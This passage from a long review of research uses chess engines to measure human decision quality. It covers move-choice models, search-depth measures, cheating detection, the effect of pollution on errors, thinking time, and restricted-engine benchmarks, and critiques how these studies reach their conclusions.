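which is 1 for the best move and gets closer to 0 as moves get worse. If the best move has probability p, each other move has probability p^(1/y), and p takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The number s measures sensitivity. A player with a low s notices small differences between moves. The number c measures consistency, and a player with a high c makes fewer large mistakes.

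Suppose Black's knight move and queen capture were the only legal moves in the example. With the values of s and c that Regan and Haworth estimated, a player rated 2700 would choose the queen capture 32% of the time and a player rated 1600 37% of the time. If the inferior move instead lost one pawn unit in a level position, the figures would be 10% and 21%. A single small error is therefore almost no evidence of a player's strength, and even a large one is only weak evidence.

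To estimate s and c, Regan and Haworth took games between players with nearly equal ratings and looked for the values that best reproduced how often those players chose the best move, the second-best and so on. Each set contained at least 5,000 moves. These are results for 2006 to 2009:

| Elo rating | s | Agreement with the engine | Average scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
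| 2500 | 0.093 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

A player rated 1,100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 99.8% in a match, but agrees with the engine's choice only 13 percentage points more often. Average loss separates players better, since it more than doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. Its relationship with rating is less regular among weaker players, and those rated 1800 did slightly better than those rated 1900.

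The value of s for a given rating hardly changed over three decades. For players rated 2500, s was 0.091 in 1976–1979, 0.092 in 1991–1994 and 0.093 in 2006–2009. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no inflation in Elo ratings, contrary to what many chess players believed.

Once researchers know which values go with which rating, they can estimate a rating from a set of moves. Regan (2024) does this in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling At Chess* for a 1979 Montreal tournament where Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place. Karpov's moves give a rating of 2625 ± 155, and Tal's give 2730 ± 185. Their official ratings were 2705 and 2615, respectively. The margins are too wide for 18 games to show which of them played better.

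The estimates of s and c are meaningful only for the engine and model version that produced them. Using Stockfish 11 and a model with an extra term for search depth, Regan estimates s at 0.041 for the whole tournament, which corresponds to a rating of 2575. With Rybka and the 2011 model, players rated 2500 to 2600 had an s of about 0.09.

### Moves that look good too early

Engines search one ply deep, then two, then three, and revise their scores each time. Regan first tried to use these intermediate scores by giving each player a typical depth of thinking. The estimates were unstable, and the depth often drifted toward zero regardless of the players' strength. He came to think he had been wrong to treat depth mainly as a trait of the player, because the position also influences how long someone keeps looking.

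Biswas and Regan (2015), in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, measure a feature of moves that they call swing. At each search depth, they calculate the scaled gap in evaluation between a move and the move that looks best at that depth. They then subtract the gap at the final depth from the gap at each depth and add up the differences to get the swing. It is positive for a move that looks worse at first than it turns out to be, and negative for a trap.

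In the trapped queen example, Move A (taking the pawn) scores +1 in searches of one to three plies and −8 at four plies, while Move B (the quiet move) scores 0 at all four depths.

- A looks best at the first three depths, so its gap is 0. Its final gap is ln 9 = 2.20, and its swing is 3 × (0 − 2.20) = −6.6.
- B has a gap of ln 2 = 0.69 at the first three depths and none at the end, so its swing is 3 × 0.69 = +2.1.

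Biswas and Regan used Stockfish to analyze thousands of tournament games to a depth of 19 plies. The next table shows how often players found the best move, grouped by how much Stockfish's evaluation of that move changed as it searched deeper.

| Swing of the best move | Players rated 2200 | Players rated 2700 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 62% | 72% |
| 1 to 2 | 35% | 45% |
| 2 to 3 | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 4 | 24% | 33% |
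| 4 or more | 21% | 29% |

Strong players found the best move more often at every level of swing, but a difference in swing had a much larger effect than a 500-point difference in rating. Similarly, Anderson and colleagues found using tablebases that the difficulty of the position predicted errors better than skill did.

Ties provide a useful check, because two moves with the same final score are equally good by the engine's evaluation. Players should choose each about half the time, but they choose the one the engine lists first about 58% of the time. In Biswas and Regan's data, the move listed first had an average swing of 1.27, compared with 1.99 for the one listed second. Players seem to prefer moves whose merits show up early, even when another move has the same final score.

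Biswas and Regan also constructed a measure of how difficult a position is. They calculate how much the engine's list of scores changes from each search depth to the next, and multiply this by the depth at which half of the total change has occurred. Players rated 2700 found the best move 91% of the time in the easiest group of positions and 40% of the time in the hardest. For players rated 2200, the figures were 85% and 32%.

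Some of these misses may not be mistakes. Where the scores are still changing at 18 or 19 plies, a deeper search might change them again, so the engine's choice is least reliable in the positions that count as hardest. When several moves are nearly equal, their order may also change with search depth, and choosing a lower-ranked one does little harm.

When a mistaken move looked best at some lower depth, Regan and Biswas define its depth of satisficing as one ply less than the depth at which the engine exposes the mistake. The depth of satisficing is 14 for Kramnik's capture against Anand. Stockfish already rated that capture favourably at depth 9, so a player who stopped there would have made the same choice. Because a single move gives only a range of possible search depths, *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data* (2016) compares players by the average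 depth at which the engine exposes their errors.

### From scores to causes

A score measures how far a move fell short of what a strong engine would play against its own best replies. Strittmatter and colleagues point out that the score cannot isolate a behavioural cause, because the engine can calculate things no human can. Black may have lost 0.19 because the refutation of the queen capture was too deep to find, because Black was behind and grabbed a pawn without checking, or because Black knew the move was slightly inferior but expected the opponent to make a mistake. Strittmatter and colleagues compare each player with a restricted engine to separate some of these possibilities.

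Investigators of cheating face a similar problem. Regan's program uses a player's rating to predict how often they will agree with the engine, then measures how far their actual agreement exceeds the prediction. In his example, an honest player would reach the observed level about once in 5,000 attempts. He estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat in games played in person. Even if every cheater reached that level, the chance that this player cheated would be only 33% to 50%. Online, where he estimates that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 players cheat, the same score would imply a chance of 96% to 99%. The conclusion therefore depends on how common cheating is, which cannot be determined from the player's moves.

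The choice of measure can also change the result. Bilalić and colleagues scored 11.6 million moves from games involving the top 20 players, the top 20 juniors and the top 20 players over 65 in each year from 1985 to 2021. To test whether people played better as engines improved, they correlated the strength of the best available engine with the quality of play. When they measured quality by agreement with the engine, the correlation was much stronger for the top players (0.70) than for the seniors (0.18). When they measured it by the winning chance lost per move, where a negative correlation means improvement, the correlation was slightly stronger for the seniors (−0.57) than for the top players (−0.47). Since engines and players both improved over the period, these correlations don't show that engines caused the improvement.

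Künn and colleagues placed air sensors in a German church hall that hosted a chess tournament on Monday evenings in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Fine particles from traffic and industry drifted in from outside, so the air varied from week to week for reasons the players did not control, which gave the study a way to identify a cause. The data cover 121 players and about 30,000 moves, excluding the first 14 moves of each game.

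Stockfish found a better move than the one played 43% of the time, and the average loss on those moves was 1.58 pawn units. The largest loss was over 107 units, presumably because the engine assigns huge scores to forced checkmates. To keep such cases from dominating the results, the researchers used the logarithm of the loss. They also counted "meaningful errors", moves the engine's annotations marked as mistakes or blunders, which made up 8% of the total. Higher-rated players made fewer of them (a correlation of about −0.6), so the measure tracks skill.

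The study compared each player's moves on evenings with cleaner and dirtier air, adjusting for temperature, noise, carbon dioxide and the difference in rating between opponents. An increase of 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raised the probability of a meaningful error by 2.1 percentage points, or about 26% of the average rate. Among moves that were worse than the engine's choice, the same increase raised the loss by 10.8%.

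The tournaments covered only 21 evenings, so a few unusual ones could have had a large influence. But players in Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019 also made more errors on days when outdoor pollution readings were higher, especially shortly before the time limit at move 40. The evidence that dirty air makes people play worse is therefore fairly good. We can't tell from the engine scores whether the dirty air made players calculate less far ahead, overlook more of what was on the board or take less care.

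## How long players think, and whether it helps

Chess clocks record how long each player thought before moving, which engine scores do not measure. A player who thinks longer can examine more of the game tree but has less time for later moves, and a player whose clock runs out loses. Simon doubted that people could decide when to stop thinking by estimating whether another minute was worth the effort. Researchers have since defined what such an estimate would include and tested whether people act as if they had made it.

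### What another minute is worth

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. Let m be the move a player would choose now and m′ the move they would choose after thinking. U′ is the value of a move as the player would judge it after thinking, and C is the cost of the time. With that cost as a separate term, as in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011), the formula is

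value of computation = E[U′(m′) − U′(m)] − C

where E means the average over everything the thinking might reveal, weighted by probability.

Suppose White judges moves by the chance of winning and has two candidates. White knows that move A has a 60% chance. Move B seems to have a 55% chance, but a minute's thought would show that it really has either 75% or 35%, with equal probability. Without that minute, White plays A. With it, White switches to B if B turns out to have a 75% chance, which gains 15 points, and otherwise still plays A and gains nothing. The expected gain is therefore 7.5 points. If a minute on the clock is worth 2 points, the value of computation is 5.5 points and White should think. If White is so short of time that a minute is worth 10 points, the value is −2.5 points and White should play A at once.

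Thinking doesn't help if it cannot change the move. If B's value could only turn out to be 59% or 51%, White would play A in both cases, so another minute of thought would not help even if it took no time off the clock.

According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), a player should stop thinking when no further computation has a positive value, counting the value of the later computations it makes possible. Suppose move A is worth 60%, move B looks like 50%, and each of two minutes of thought would raise or lower the estimate for B by 8 points. The first minute can raise B only to 58%, so it has no value by itself. But there is a one-in-four chance that both minutes raise the estimate, putting B at 66%, 6 points above A, so the average gain is 1.5 points. The player stops if the first minute lowers the estimate, so the plan takes a minute and a half on average. If each minute used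 takes away half a point, the plan loses 0.75 points on average, which is less than it gains. A player who considered only the next minute would never start.

Russell and Wefald used their theory to control a program's search in the board game Othello, and *Selecting Computations* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) describes the results as encouraging. Applied to people, the theory predicts when they will stop searching, without requiring them to do its calculations.

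### A game that shows each step of planning

Since nobody can observe a chess player's thoughts, cognitive scientists designed a game in which people plan with mouse clicks. The player moves a cartoon spider three steps across a web, where each of 16 locations hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking a location reveals the amount but takes three seconds. The game is small enough for researchers to calculate the optimal policy, which specifies where to click next and when to stop.

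The 95 participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the optimal policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They explored whichever route looked best so far on 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal policy does so on 75% to 100% of clicks, depending on how costly a click is.

People were worse at deciding when to stop. Under the optimal policy, stopping depends mainly on how far the best route is ahead of the next best, and less on the best route's value. Participants gave that value almost as much weight as it has in the optimal policy, but gave the lead only about a third of its optimal weight. A satisficer stops because a route is good in itself, so people leaned further towards satisficing than they should have.

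People adapted well when the researchers changed the game. If only the first location on each route could hold a large sum, they tended to check the first locations. If only the last one could, they followed a route to its end despite small losses on the way. The optimal policy predicted people's clicks better than combinations of simple rules, such as satisficing or a depth limit, in seven of the eight environments tested. A policy that considered only the value of the next click, like the player who never starts in the example above, predicted people's clicks poorly.

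These results show that people can allocate a limited number of steps nearly optimally when a screen records what they have found. Chess players have to keep the lines in their heads, and they face an opponent.

### Longer thought where it pays

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of thinking in chess by comparing a shallow engine search with a deep one. The move Stockfish chooses after searching one ply represents a player's first impression, and a 15-ply search represents the truth. The benefit of computation is the difference in the chance of winning between the best move and the first impression, with both moves evaluated by the deep search.

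In one position, the one-ply search chooses to capture a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that this capture stops the queen defending Black's king and allows a rook sacrifice that leads to checkmate. Black should offer to exchange queens instead, so the benefit of computation is high. In another position, both searches choose the same capture, so the benefit is zero.

Russek and colleagues applied this measure to 12.5 million Lichess games from 2019, in 11 time formats. In every format, players spent longer on moves where the benefit was larger. When the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, roughly 1% of the starting clock in both cases. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. It remained when the researchers replaced the one-ply search with a program trained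 to imitate weaker players, so it was not simply a result of Stockfish's one-ply search resembling strong players' first impressions.

This measure assumes that players know what their thinking will reveal. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, like the one in the two-move example. For each of the five moves that looked best at one ply, they assumed a range of possible true values around the first impression, with a wider range where the shallow and deep searches disagreed more. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. It also explained why players paused in positions where their first impression was correct but several other moves might have turned out better. The calculation still takes the size of the uncertainty from the deep search, which players cannot see.

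The researchers then measured the cost of time directly. For each combination of clock time and engine score, they calculated how often players went on to win, and compared players with more and less time left. Using up time cost more when less remained, and the cost grew faster than in proportion to the time used. A simple function with both properties says that spending t of the remaining T seconds costs a(t/T)^b, with b above 1. Thinking that improves the position by ΔU is then worthwhile for up to

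t = T × (ΔU / a)^(1/b)

seconds. If b is 2, a benefit four times as large justifies thinking only twice as long, and a player with half as much time left should think for half as long.

Players' thinking times also rose less than proportionally with the benefit, and they were longer in formats with more time. But players did not follow the calculated policy closely. They responded less than they should have to the time on their clocks, and they moved slowest when they had a moderate amount of time left. The format also affected how long they thought even when the clock time, position and benefit were the same, which should not happen if only the remaining time matters. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each format and reuse it.

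There is strong evidence that players think longer in positions where thinking helps more, but the reason is less certain. Positions where a first impression misleads are probably also confusing, and people take longer over confusing choices in many tasks. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the shape of the relationship between thinking time and its benefit, but they argue that it doesn't explain the differences between formats.

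Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared how players with different amounts of time handled the same two middlegame positions, each of which had occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, a one-ply search already finds the best move. In the other, a deep search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players in slower formats thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much larger in the second. They also chose better moves there when they had more time, up to a point, while extra time made no difference to move quality in the first.

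In the second position, weaker players gained most from the slower formats, and the strongest players already chose good moves in the fastest one. But players choose their own format, so those who like slow games may differ from those who like fast ones. The two positions also differ in many ways besides how much thinking helps.

### Slower moves are worse moves

Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, found that professional chess players were less likely to choose the best move when they thought longer, though one might expect the opposite if players think longer where it helps. They studied more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 games between professionals rated at least 2500, leaving out each player's first 15 moves. They used Stockfish 17, searching 22 plies, to check whether each player had chosen the best move.

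The table shows how many percentage points less likely players were to play the best move for each extra minute they spent thinking. Both columns compare moves by the same player in the same game and adjust for the move number and which side is ahead. The last column also adjusts for the time left on the clock and two measures of difficulty.

| Format | Typical time per player | Basic comparison | With clock and difficulty |
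|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | At least 2 hours | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Rapid | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds per move | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Blitz | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 66.6 | 55.0 |

A minute is a third of the starting clock in blitz and less than 1% of it in classical chess, so the rows are hard to compare. Sunde and colleagues sorted each format's moves into ten equal groups from fastest to slowest. The chance of playing the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, by similar amounts in all three formats.

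This does not show that thinking harms a player's choices. Suppose a player's chance of finding the best move depends on both the position and the time spent.

| | After 10 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy position | 90% | 95% |
| Hard position | 30% | 50% |

A player might sensibly spend 10 seconds on easy positions and 60 on hard ones. Their fast moves could then succeed 90% of the time and their slow moves 50%, even though thinking longer would help in both kinds of position.

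Sunde and colleagues tried to control for difficulty using the number of positions Stockfish had to examine to complete its search and the gap in value between the best and second-best moves. Adding these measures and the remaining time reduced the association by only about a fifth. Other measures, such as the number of legal moves or the depth at which Stockfish first found the best move, left it much the same. The association also held in middlegames and endgames, for players who were ahead or behind, and when the researchers measured the loss in pawn units instead of agreement with the engine.

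They conclude that the remaining association probably reflects how hard the player finds the position, which an engine's workload captures only in part. A person may struggle to think of a quiet defensive move that Stockfish finds with very little searching. The researchers tested this with Maia, a neural network that predicts human moves without searching. Professionals played better in positions where Maia's choice was close to the best move, which suggests that Maia captures some of what people find hard. Adding Maia's predictions did not remove the association. But the researchers used a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900, at least 600 points below the professionals, so it may be a poor guide to what a grandmaster finds difficult. Nobody has measured that difficulty directly, and the explanation rests on ruling out alternatives.

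Professionals also took longer when the two best moves were close in value, even though choosing the worse one would lose them little. This is consistent with the theory if players do not know that the moves are nearly equal until they have examined them.

### When something else limits the time

To learn whether thinking helps, researchers need cases where difficulty does not determine how long people think. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues asked players to think aloud while looking for the best move in several tactical positions, with five minutes for each. According to Vidulich and Tsang's summary in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (2026), players' final moves were better than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. This held for both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker one (1836).

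| Players who kept the first move they mentioned | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

Each comparison involves the same person and position, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the improvement. But the first move someone mentions may not be the one they would play if they had to move at once, so the experiment may overstate the gain.

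Tournaments provide the other kind of evidence, because organisers set the time limits. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a computer to find blunders by leading grandmasters in rapid games from six tournaments in Monaco and in classical games between the same players. Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 grandmasters who played each other in both a classical and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999.

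| | Slower games | Faster games |
|---|---|---|
| Monaco players: average time per move | About 3 minutes | Under 30 seconds |
| Blunders per 1,000 moves | 5.02 | 6.85 |
| Wijk aan Zee: average time per move | 3 minutes | 7.5 seconds |
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error in pawn units | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move in pawn units | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Less time made grandmasters play worse in both comparisons, but psychologists disagree about how much worse. Fernand Gobet, responding to Chabris and Hearst in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, pointed out that a more than sixfold cut in thinking time had raised the number of blunders by only 36.5%. He argued that the increase should have been larger if skill depended mainly on search, so the results could equally support the view that experts rely on recognising patterns.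 He also objected that the statistical test treated blunders as independent, although one blunder may lead to another.

Losing five sixths of the search need not weaken play as much as Gobet's argument assumes, because the game tree grows so fast with depth. A player who examined all 35 legal moves at every ply would lose only about half a ply of depth, and one who considered three moves at each ply would lose about 1.6 plies. A modest rise in blunders is therefore weak evidence of how much grandmasters depend on search.

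Two other results cited in favour of recognition are also weaker than they seem. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, argued that skill differences come mostly from fast processes, because blitz results largely matched players' ordinary ratings. Vidulich and Tsang report that blitz rankings accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in rankings by rating. But rankings can stay the same when everyone plays worse.

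Gobet and Simon argued in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) that Kasparov played only slightly worse when he faced several strong opponents at once and had little time for each move. His performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646. At that level he would score about 35% against his usual self, and Vidulich and Tsang note that critics thought it would have ranked him around 60th in the world.

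Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received more time. Players averaged over six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20 and under two minutes on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss per move rose as the deadline approached. After move 40 they slowed down again, and the loss fell sharply. Such a sudden change at the deadline is hard to explain without the clock, although some games end before move 41, so the positions before and after the deadline may differ.

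As in the data of Sunde and colleagues, slow moves in these matches were usually worse than those made in under a minute. The exception was the five moves before the deadline, when fast moves were much worse. Fast moves made with five minutes or less on the clock lost more than fast moves made with plenty of time. Players with time to spare move quickly when the choice looks easy, but in time trouble they have to move quickly in hard positions as well.

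More time doesn't improve every kind of decision. The four-in-a-row players given 20 seconds per move planned deeper than those given 5 but played no better. In chess, the type of position seems to matter. In an experiment in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), players gave a fast choice and then their best one. Lower-rated players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

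### Thinking until the evidence is strong enough

Psychologists often describe a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, a person choosing between two options keeps a running total that starts at zero. The total drifts towards the better option at a rate δ, with random noise on top, and the person chooses when it reaches +b or −b. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

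chance of choosing correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−2δb))

average time = (b / δ) × tanh(δb)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The time a particular decision takes does not appear in the first formula. The person always stops with the same amount of evidence, so quick and slow decisions of equal difficulty are equally accurate. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) calls this speed-accuracy independence. Demanding more evidence by raising b makes decisions both slower and more accurate.

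A harder decision has a smaller δ, because each moment of thought reveals less. With b = 2:

| | Chance of choosing correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy decision (δ = 1) | 98% | 1.9 |
| Hard decision (δ = 0.25) | 73% | 3.7 |

A researcher who mixes easy and hard decisions will therefore find that slower choices are worse, even though time and accuracy are unrelated within each kind. Sunde and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with the standard model, which they take to predict that longer decisions are better at a given level of difficulty. This conclusion depends on how well their measures hold difficulty constant. If positions still differ in difficulty in ways the engine misses, even the simple model can produce the pattern they found.

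*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* favours a model in which people don't know in advance how different the options are. Someone who has thought for a long time without a clear preference can infer that the options are probably close. More thought is then unlikely to be worth the time, so it makes sense to settle for weaker evidence. As a result, slower choices are less accurate even when people time their decisions as well as possible. The paper cites laboratory evidence that slower choices are less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when experimenters reward speed. Chess shows a similar contrast between moves that players choose to spend longer on and games in which the organisers shorten the clock.

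The professional games are harder to reconcile with the idea that people have a fast, careless way of thinking and a slow, accurate one, because fast moves should then be worse. They fit better with a theory in which people decide quickly when intuition and calculation agree and slowly when they conflict. Sunde and colleagues did not fit any of these models to the thinking times. Most of the models also describe a choice between two options, while a chess position offers dozens. The recorded times also leave out some thinking, because players can work out a reply during the opponent's turn and play it at once.

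## Separating limits of calculation from errors of judgement

An engine score measures how much a move worsened the player's position, and clock times record how long the player spent on it. To find out whether the player could have done better, researchers also need to estimate what someone with the same limits on calculation, but no lapse of judgement, would have played. Strittmatter and colleagues get this estimate from an engine whose search is restricted so that it plays about as well as the professionals in their data. Its limited search causes mistakes, but a lead, fatigue or time pressure does not change how it plays. If professionals make mistakes more often than the engine when they are ahead, limited calculation should not be the reason.

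### One position, two engines

The data come from 1,982 tournament games, played from 2014 to 2017, in which both players had a rating of at least 2500. Leaving out each player's first 15 moves left 106,391 moves. For every position, the researchers found the move that Stockfish 8 would choose after searching 12 plies. At that depth the engine plays at a level of about 2700, close to the players' average rating of 2680. A strong engine, Stockfish 8 searching 21 plies, then scored both the player's move and the restricted engine's move. The difference is the deviation:

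Δ = loss from the restricted engine's move − loss from the player's move

A positive Δ means the player did better than the restricted engine. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the restricted engine chooses B.

| Move | Strong engine's score for the player | Loss in pawn units | Δ if the player chooses this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | 0 | +0.30 |
| B | +0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.40 |

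Choosing B would look like a mistake if the researchers considered only the loss. But its deviation is zero because an engine of similar strength also missed A. Only C is worse than the player's calculating ability would explain.

This reasoning treats the restricted engine's mistakes as a stand-in for the mistakes that the player's own limits would have caused. Call the loss from those limits alone L*. The quantity that the researchers want is

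D = L* − loss from the player's move

Nobody can observe L*, so the method uses Δ instead of D. In the example, if the player calculated as well as they could and played C because it looked best, L* is 0.70 and D is 0. The player made no error of judgement, but Δ is −0.40. If the player could easily have found A but carelessly played B, D is −0.30 but Δ is 0.

Such mismatches do no harm if they are equally common in all the situations that the researchers compare. Strittmatter and colleagues assume something stronger. For any circumstance x, such as being ahead,

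P(Δ ≠ 0 | x) = P(D ≠ 0 | x)

The researchers assume that players differ from the restricted engine exactly as often as they differ from their own best calculation. They make this assumption separately for better and worse moves, and acknowledge that nobody can test it. Suppose that mismatches between the engine and players' own calculation add 10 percentage points to the measured share of worse moves in level positions. If they also add 10 points when players are ahead, the comparison between the two situations is still right. If they add 18, the estimated effect of being ahead will include 8 points that have nothing to do with judgement.

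An earlier version of the study, *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), called the restricted engine's play a "rational benchmark". The revision calls it a benchmark of bounded rationality, which is more accurate for an engine that stops at 12 plies.

### What the comparison found

On 60% of moves, the strong engine scored the player's choice and the restricted engine's choice equally. The player's choice scored higher on 17.5% of moves and lower on 22.3%. Strittmatter and colleagues then compared moves by the same player in the same game to see what made deviations more likely. The table gives the change in percentage points associated with each factor, holding the others constant.

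| Factor | Better than the restricted engine | Worse than the restricted engine |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by more than half a pawn unit | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| Behind by more than half a pawn unit | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Strong engine needs ten more seconds to search the position | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The +0.1 and the −0.1 are too small to distinguish from zero. Being ahead has the largest effect in the table, more than a third of the average rate of worse moves. The researchers suggest that players who are ahead become less focused or choose inferior but less risky moves, and that players who are behind try harder, perhaps because they see a level position as their reference point and dislike falling below it.

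The last row measures complexity by how long the strong engine takes to finish its search. Complex positions produce more deviations in both directions, but this is weak evidence about judgement. Suppose the player and the restricted engine each find the best move 90% of the time, independently of each other. The player will do better on 9% of moves and worse on 9%. In a harder position, where each finds the best move 60% of the time, both figures rise to 24%. Two equally strong players who make different mistakes will therefore outperform each other more often in hard positions, even if neither ever has a lapse. For the same reason, the 17.5% of moves on which professionals beat the engine do not show that intuition is sometimes better than calculation, as the researchers suggest.

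Players with an hour less on the clock make more moves that are worse than the engine's and fewer that are better. When the researchers also adjusted for the time spent on the move itself, the effect on worse moves grew from 2.5 to 9.4 points. But the restricted engine searches 12 plies no matter how little time the player has left. A person with two minutes left cannot search as far as they could with an hour, so playing worse than the engine may reflect only a tighter limit on calculation. Isolating errors of judgement would require an engine whose search also got shallower as the player's clock ran down.

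Some of the worse moves may also be deliberate. According to Sunde and colleagues, Carow and Witzig (2024) found in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess* that professionals play less riskily under time pressure. A safe move may score badly and still be sensible when the player has no time to check a sharper one.

According to the abstract of the restricted-engine study, faster decisions deviate more often from the benchmark but are better on average. The study's estimates support the second claim but contradict the first. Each extra minute of thought is associated with a 0.7-point increase in the share of moves that are better than the engine's and a 1.5-point increase in the share that are worse, so slower decisions deviate more often. As in the later study of thinking times, players probably spend longer on positions they find hard.

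The researchers use the number of moves already played to measure fatigue. Later in the game, players beat the restricted engine less often. If they were tired, they should also fall short of it more often, but they don't. They may instead beat it less often because late positions have fewer pieces, so a 12-ply search covers more of what matters and the engine makes fewer mistakes for a person to improve on.

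### Is it the lead or the comparison?

Being ahead or behind is the factor most likely to affect judgement itself, because neither changes how much time a player has to calculate. Strittmatter and colleagues repeated their analysis in several ways, and the estimates varied more than their phrase "broadly similar" suggests.

| Version of the analysis | Ahead: worse moves | Behind: worse moves | Behind: better moves |
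|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | +7.9 | −2.5 | +3.1 |
| Komodo 9 as the restricted engine | +6.3 | −2.1 | +2.0 |
| Leaving out positions that score exactly 0.00 | +4.5 | −5.9 | +0.6 |
| Comparing moves across players and games | +3.3 | +4.0 | +1.4 |

About one position in six scores exactly 0.00, often because the players can force a draw by repeating moves. It is hard to go wrong in many of these positions, so the player and the restricted engine tend to get the same score. Including them therefore overstates how well people play in level positions that are still contested. Leaving them out reduces the estimated effect of being ahead by more than two fifths, and makes the increase in better moves by players who are behind too small to distinguish from zero.

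The last row of the table reverses one of the main findings. When the researchers compare moves across players and games, players who are behind make more moves worse than the engine's and play worse overall. Players having a bad day tend both to fall behind and to keep making mistakes, which is a good reason to compare moves only within the same game.

But comparing moves within a game introduces its own error, because the score depends on the player's earlier mistakes. A player often goes from level to behind by making a mistake, which is counted as a mistake made while level. Similarly, a mistake that loses a lead is counted as one made while ahead.

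Comparing a player's moves within a game can make them seem to err less after falling behind, even if their play never changes. Suppose a player makes 27 moves per game after the opening, the average in this data, and errs on one move in five whatever the score. Suppose also that the first mistake puts them behind for the rest of the game. If that mistake comes on the second move, they have erred on half their moves in level positions and will err on about a fifth of the rest, so they seem to improve. Late first mistakes have the opposite effect, but they don't fully cancel it out. A within-game comparison of the kind that Strittmatter and colleagues use would find that this player errs about 4 percentage points less often when behind.

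Comparing players with the restricted engine does not rule out mechanical effects of this kind, although the researchers argue that it does. Only the player's move determines the next position, so the move the engine would have chosen has no effect on whether the player falls behind. The 2.5-point decrease in worse moves by players who are behind is smaller than the spurious effect in this calculation, so it is weak evidence that people try harder when they are losing.

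The two ways of comparing moves probably err in opposite directions, so the true effect of being ahead probably lies between 3.3 and 7.9 points. The estimate is positive in every version of the analysis. The effect of being behind could be positive, negative or zero.

### When a worse score is not a worse move

Even if players who are ahead really do play worse moves more often, those moves need not be errors. A player with a lead of ten pawn units may give up one to reach a simpler ending. The strong engine records a loss of one unit, although the chance of winning hardly changes and may even rise if the simpler ending is harder to misplay. The main results count how often a player's move scores lower than the engine's, so this choice counts as much as a blunder that loses the game.

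The effect also appears with small leads, which safe play alone would not explain. Strittmatter and colleagues found that players with a lead of 0.3 to 0.7 pawn units were 7.5 percentage points more likely than players in level positions to make a move worse than the engine's. The difference was 8.9 points for leads of 0.7 to 1.6 units and 11.1 points for larger ones. A player who leads by half a pawn cannot give much of it away, so safe play probably explains the increase with larger leads better than it explains the effect of a small lead. These estimates are probably too high as well, because they also come from comparing moves within games and include the positions that score 0.00.

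Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, found that the average error per move grows with the size of the advantage, whichever side is ahead. The increase was much steeper for people than for computers. Its presence in computer play suggests that part of it comes from measuring errors in pawn units. The steeper increase for people suggests that they also play differently when one side is far ahead, whether from carelessness, caution or desperation.

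Counting the size of each deviation as well as its direction changes the result for players who are behind. Strittmatter and colleagues shrink large deviations by taking the logarithm of 1 + |Δ| and then restoring the sign. By this measure, players who are behind do slightly worse relative to the engine than they do in level positions, although they beat it more often, so their shortfalls must be larger.

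This may also be an effect of the scale. The logarithm does not adjust for how lopsided the position is, so losing one more unit in a hopeless position counts as much as losing one in a level position. A player in a lost position may also deliberately choose a bad move to set a trap. The researchers prefer to count deviations because counts do not depend on the unit.

### Changing the engine

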